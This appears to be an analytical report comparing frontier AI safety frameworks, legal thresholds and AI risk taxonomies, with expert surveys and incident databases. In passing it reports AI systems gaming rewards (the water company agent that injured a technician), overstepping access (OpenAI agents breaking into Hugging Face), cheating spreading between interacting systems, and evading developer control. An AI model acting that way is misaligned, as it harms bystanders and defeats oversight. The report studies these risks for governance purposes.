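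OpenAI applied this kind of margin to Astra in August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that the model might be "Critical". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before deployment.

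### What each framework covers

The categories came largely from the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks were a foundation for the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

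- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Code's cyber category is broader. It covers attacks in which criminals closely direct a model's hacking, as well as attacks that a model carries out by itself.

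China's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance rather than law. Version 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, divides risks into three groups. The first group is inherent in the technology, such as models that nobody can explain. The second comes from how it is used, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. The third covers wider effects, such as lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and systems that escape human control. The framework grades risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, so the same model can get different grades in different uses. It covers far more than SB 53, but it does not set a capability level at which a developer must hold a model back.

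OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other areas for research, including autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological risks, and removes persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reports that safety experts disagreed about the changes, though some praised the clearer categories. Three months later, the Commission put manipulation on its mandatory list, and OpenAI included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework* the following year. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

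Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, although Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks and manipulation under misuse, and covers machine-learning research and misalignment in a separate part.

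| Framework | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control or misalignment | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, mandatory risks | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes |
| SB 53 | CBRN | If without meaningful oversight | Yes | No | No |
| China, version 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate class | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical | Yes | Research areas only | Yes | No |
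| OpenAI, Governance | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, but no published tiers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The frameworks also differ on how large a harm must be. The Preparedness Framework addresses harms that cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's figures. Anthropic gives no number and refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

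### Why they test capabilities

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and finds that capability thresholds are one of their shared components. Developers use these thresholds mainly because they can measure a model's hacking ability before release, but not the intentions of future customers. A model is equally able to answer a question about how a virus spreads whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist asks it.

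Structural risk is even harder to test for, because it depends on what rivals, customers and governments do after a model's release. A rule against releasing any model that contributes to structural harm would be almost impossible to apply.

The frameworks still use intent as a category, as in DeepMind's "misuse" heading. Weapons thresholds, however, describe users by skill and resources rather than motive. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A threshold based on skill is easier to test than one based on motive, because an evaluator can recruit volunteers with science degrees for an uplift trial but cannot recruit a representative sample of terrorists.

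A threshold sets a sharp cutoff for a risk that may rise gradually. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its 2025 framework. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but has not yet reached a critical level.

### A threshold that is hard to measure

A threshold can cover a concrete domain and still lack a clear test, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does. A model could meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company could also meet it if the rate of AI progress doubled and automation plausibly accounted for much of the increase.

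Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report. In the example above,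 a factor of 1.97 would give about a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since by the time faster progress appears on a benchmark, the research behind it is finished. But Zinner notes that outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not published enough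 of the evidence.

Crossing the threshold in Anthropic's policy brings fewer obligations than it once would have. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for threats, and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protection against the strongest plausible attackers, but does not promise to follow them alone. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It thus cites competition as a reason to promise less, but none of the policy's thresholds measures the risk that competition creates.

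Misalignment doesn't fit a capability test well either, because it is a disposition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses it by arguing for several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. OpenAI has likewise introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released to the public. An argument can include evidence that a threshold would ignore, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that a company has fallen short.

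### Harms that fall outside the lists

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition excludes most slow, reversible harms. SB 53 excludes many more because the harm must come from a single incident. If 1,000 hospitals each lost one patient because their doctors had come to rely on faulty software, the 1,000 deaths would be twenty times the law's threshold of 50, but no single incident would come near it.

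The Code's broader list includes risks to public mental health and economic security, so signatories at least have to consider slow harms. But many of these harms may not count as systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced models. For example, older chatbots can also make lonely people dependent on them.

Physical harm gets little attention as a category of its own. The Commission treats the control of physical systems as a source of risk, but none of the company frameworks has a threshold for robots or industrial equipment. The injury at the water company would fall far below all of their severity levels, as would a thousand similar injuries at a thousand companies unless someone counted them together.

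Thresholds can also draw effort towards whatever a company has promised to measure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy welcomes the removal of some old requirements that they felt had distorted the company's safety work.

Defenders of the narrow lists can reply that it is fair to hold developers responsible only for risks they can assess. No company can test before release whether its model will help make human work unnecessary twenty years later, and withholding one model would probably change little. A duty to assess such risks may produce only paperwork, because nobody could check whether a company had met it. Other laws, including those on employment, product safety and machinery, also deal with many of the harms missing from the lists, and the Commission notes that other EU laws complement the Code's safety chapter.

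This is a convincing reason to keep structural risks out of decisions about releasing a single model. Governments are better placed to handle those risks because they can change the rules for every competitor at once. The reason is less convincing for slow and physical harms, because researchers have already measured several of them. Tests with robot arms have compared how often models carry out hazardous instructions, and trials with tens of thousands of participants have measured how persuasive models are.

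OpenAI nevertheless describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may be the best way to address it. Monitoring can catch an influence campaign that no laboratory test would predict. But the Code requires measurable tiers for its four mandatory risks, including manipulation, and lets signatories use other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI's published summary gives no tiers for manipulation, though the full version it must send to the AI Office may contain them.

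The trial of chatbots with Turkish students showed that some slow harms can also be measured before a product reaches most of its users. A regulator could require a similar trial for a tutoring product without asking its developer to predict how education will change.

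## How well the classifications work

A regulator who wants to know which harms a policy leaves out needs a longer list to compare it with. *The AI risk repository*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is one of the longest. Its latest version, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Researchers have since used its categories to poll experts, sort incidents and test rival taxonomies, which provides some evidence of how well such categories work.

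### How MIT combined 74 documents

The MIT team and its partners found 17,288 articles and reports, and used software that learned from their early choices to decide which to read first. They kept 43 documents and later added 31 more that experts recommended. They copied out each risk in its original wording, then built two classifications by trial and error. For causes, they started from Yampolskiy's grid, coded a sample of risks, changed whatever did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable.

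The result asks three questions about each risk. The team could answer them for 1,480 of the 1,725.

| Question | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes it? | AI 42%, people 38%, other 21% |
| Intent: is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before 13%, other 25% |

"Other" covers unclear descriptions, and also risks that span both answers or arise from people and AI together.

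The second classification sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The average document covered only 8 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% of the documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, although cheating spread through such interactions in Vaid's experiments.

These percentages are shares of entries in documents, not of actual harms. A document that divides discrimination into ten entries adds ten times as much to discrimination's share as one with a single entry. The shares also depend on who writes such documents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from two fields, AI safety and AI ethics. A language model judged that 95.4% of the papers did not substantively engage with the tensions between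 the fields. If the people who write classifications are as divided as these two fields, that would help explain why most of their lists are incomplete.

Yampolskiy asked when a system became dangerous, whereas MIT's coders asked when the risk occurs. The technician at the water company broke her arm after deployment, so her case would count towards the 62% of risks coded as post-deployment, even though the faulty reward dates from training. Developers who relied on the 62% to find causes would therefore look at the wrong stage first.

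*The AI risk repository* acknowledges two larger limits. A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way. The repository also does not measure likelihood or severity, so an entry about plagiarism counts as much as one about a pandemic.

### What the experts' ranking measures

Several of the same researchers then asked experts to supply the missing estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

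For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and again on the assumption that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures. Without new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These are the five with the highest average severity:

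| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

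On the experts' scale, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe therefore includes outcomes in which nobody dies. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, each death is worth $100,000, whereas US regulators commonly use a figure above $10 million. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

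The scale makes it hard to compare one risk with another. Assuming practical measures are in place, the experts gave environmental harm and dangerous capabilities the same 12% chance of catastrophe. These equal ratings don't show that they think data centres' energy use is as likely as a dangerous AI system to kill a million people by 2030, because some may have been thinking of money when they rated one risk and of lives when they rated the other. The published percentages don't separate the two.

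Overlap between categories distorts the order further. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack. A terrorist who makes a biological weapon with a model's help belongs in both, as Saeri and colleagues note, so one scenario can raise both categories to the top of the list. A merged category would have a combined chance between 21.5%, if every such catastrophe counted under both, and 42.5%, if none did. The two estimates are half a percentage point apart and their intervals almost coincide, so the order between them is meaningless.

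Dividing a risk more finely can make it rank lower. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% of experts choosing them. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality got 21.6%. Someone worried about AI propaganda could reasonably have picked either. A single category covering both would have had the support of between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts, depending on how many chose both, so it might have come first.

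The leading categories also describe different stages in the chain that leads to harm. In safety engineering terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, an attack is an event, and concentration of power is a consequence. Competition is a cause that makes the others more likely. Ranking them against each other is a little like ranking drunk driving against head injuries as road dangers, when one can cause the other.

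Combining the percentages for the 18 risks into one overall probability would be misleading. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that overall probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Several of the 18 could be the same catastrophe under different names.

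The ranking also compares the opinions of different groups, because panel members rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 of them judged each one. Experts who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity among those who rated it, but eighth when the whole panel chose its main concerns. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But the panel answered before the break-ins of July 2026, and might well give higher figures for some risks now.

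The study still shows that a broad group of specialists considers many of these risks serious. They also expect safeguards to help, since they rated every risk lower when they assumed practical measures were in place. The exact order of the list deserves much less weight than these findings.

### Whether people choose the same class

If two categories overlap, two people will often put the same case in different ones. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, sorted incidents into MIT's 24 subdomains. Its two coders had a kappa between 0.88 and 0.90, which is very high. This partly resolves the doubt about MIT's categories, although news reports of past events are easier to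 code than descriptions of possible future ones.

People who classify AI incidents seem to agree less on how a system failed than on what harm it did. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, and two people independently coded 150 of them. Their agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but only moderate for how the system failed. Incident reports often leave out the technical details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by editors of that public collection of reported harms, concludes that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable. This makes it harder to choose a safeguard, because the choice depends mostly on how the system failed.

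*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort an earlier version of MIT's repository into the seven domains. The model's label matched the human one 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches were not clearly mistakes. For example, one entry describes AI-generated text that spreads both false information and bias. The MIT team filed it under discrimination and GPT-4o filed it under misinformation, and either choice is defensible. MIT's coders had to choose the single most relevant domain for each entry, which avoids double counting but doesn't remove the overlap between domains.

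*RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from news reports, lets an incident have several domain labels. This records the overlap between domains, but means their shares can add up to more than 100%. For causes, each incident gets only one answer each for entity, intent and timing. There is no "other" option, so a coder who cannot tell whether the harm was intentional has to guess.

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to measure overlap between categories from their definitions alone. They first built a taxonomy for AI agents in the workplace. They had a language model imagine what could go wrong in 2,078 real job tasks, which produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 233 cases that had actually happened and sorted everything into 15 categories with 44 subcategories. They then compared the category definitions in pairs, scoring similarity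 from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning. A second program estimated the similarity in meaning, to catch pairs like "deskilling" and "skill erosion" that use different words for much the same thing.

These are good scores, but they don't show whether people would classify the same event the same way. Two definitions can have little in common and still both fit a single event. Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal fits both "a person uses an AI system to do harm" and "an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended." Averages can also hide a few pairs of categories that are badly confused when most pairs are easy to tell apart. A better test would give the same difficult cases to many people and count how often they chose the same category.

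### Harms that the lists miss

One can look for gaps in an expert's list by collecting reports of harm from people who have never seen it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 about harm from AI and grouped them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without using any existing taxonomy. When the researchers compared the result with MIT's 24 subdomains, 13 had a full counterpart on Reddit, 8 had a partial one, and 3 had none.

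The comparison also showed harms that have no clear place in MIT's list. About 8,500 posts described grief after a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Delivery drivers complained that they could not predict how algorithms would set their pay. Office workers said their managers ordered them to use AI tools and left them to correct the results.

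Most of these harms could fit somewhere in MIT's categories, but a list can include a harm without drawing attention to it. Grief over a lost companion, for example, is a kind of emotional dependence, which comes under overreliance. A company following MIT's definition of overreliance would discourage the attachment, but the posts suggest another response, which is to give people notice and let them keep their conversations.

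The subdomains with no counterpart on Reddit include concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Their absence is hardly evidence against them, because more than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and few people could trace a shift of power in the economy to a particular product. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American. In a sample that Rowe and colleagues checked, about three in ten of the posts the model had selected were not about harm from AI. Their method works best for finding new complaints quickly.

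La Malfa and colleagues looked for gaps by comparing their 15 workplace categories with ten earlier classifications, including MIT's and Critch and Russell's. Discrimination had a full match in nine of the ten. Strategic failures and operational failures, such as an agent that disrupts a company's workflow, had no full match in any of them. Their own method also had a gap, since none of the 8,356 imagined scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks. They added that category only to cover real incidents.

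### Counting incidents

Rao and colleagues used MIT's domains to compare three sources: the risk sections of model cards (the documents developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face), the research literature in the repository, and 869 real incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
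| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The comparison suggests that developers are badly out of touch on misuse, and that criticism is probably fair. Most model cards had no risk section, and about 85% of the existing sections had nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Social and economic harm makes up 18% of researchers' entries but 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't show that researchers worry too much about such harms, since they are slow and hard to trace and so seldom make the news.

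*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains how large this effect can be. Before a harm enters a database, someone has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Suppose a dramatic fraud has an 80% chance of passing each of these six stages, which gives it a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of passing them all. If a gradual loss of skill has a 40% chance at each stage, its overall chance is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. The fraud is then 64 times as likely to reach the database, even though it is only twice as likely to pass any one stage.

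The same problem affects trends. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the database. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents that were intentional has risen every year since 2021, as has the share caused by people rather than AI systems. Criminals may well be using AI more, but the rise may also partly reflect which harms get reported as AI incidents. Around half of recent incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices, and journalists can recognise a fake video as the work of AI much more easily than a bad decision by office software.

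Incident counts are almost no help with events that have not happened. Suppose one analyst thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a certain catastrophe in the next five years, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. Five years pass without it, and the category stays empty. The first analyst gave this outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 47% chance of being right instead of 50%.

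Recorded incidents cannot show where the boundaries of the rarer, more serious categories should be. Nearly all the incidents in MIT's domain for AI safety and failures fall under one subdomain, lack of capability or robustness. They can help test whether coders recognise an unreliable system, but they include very few cases for testing whether coders can distinguish a system with its own goals from one with dangerous abilities, the kind of distinction those categories depend on.

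Safety engineers study near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together, and some have now occurred with AI. An analyst could classify the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a security breach, a misaligned system or a failure of oversight. Whether it was also a near miss for a permanent loss of control depends on how one thinks such a loss would happen, so the analyst needs a threat model before counting near misses.

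### Whether different classes need different safeguards

A clear and complete category can still be of little use to someone who has to act on it. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify scenarios using three taxonomies, including MIT's. When using MIT's taxonomy, the workers put 52% of their classifications into one of its seven domains, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". That domain covers systems that pursue the wrong goal, systems that don't work, and groups of systems that interact badly, each of which needs a different remedy. MIT's subdomains separate these problems, so the difficulty comes mainly from using only the broad domains.

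MIT's single subdomain for privacy, which is separate from attacks on AI systems, may itself be too broad. Rowe and colleagues found four kinds of privacy complaints on Reddit: leaks of personal information, leaks of company secrets, training on people's data without their consent, and surveillance. Keeping each user's session separate helps with the leaks but doesn't address training without consent.

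In the Delphi study, experts also rated who was responsible for addressing each risk. For nearly all 24 risks, they gave developers of general-purpose models a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and usually rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly. The categories therefore do little to show who should act. They may still show what a developer should do, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work.

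The safeguards in the workplace study differed most by whether an agent replaces a worker or assists one, a distinction that is not among the study's 15 categories. In scenarios that a language model wrote and labelled, 97% of those about lost skills involved an agent that assists, while 91% of those about financial losses involved one that replaces. These percentages don't measure how often such harms happen at work. For agents that replace workers, La Malfa and colleagues recommend automatic fail-safes, records that an auditor can follow, and a plan for incidents. For agents that assist, they recommend regular tests of the workers' own skills and a protected right to overrule the agent. The recommendations make sense even without the percentages, because a company cannot test the skills of a worker it has replaced.

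The water company's case is fairly easy to classify under MIT's scheme. An AI system caused the harm, unintentionally and after deployment. The closest subdomain, whose definition mentions reward hacking, is for systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. Those answers would direct the company to the agent's training, which it does not control. The company does control the agent's login, but none of MIT's three questions about causes covers what the system could access, so the answers would not lead anyone to it.
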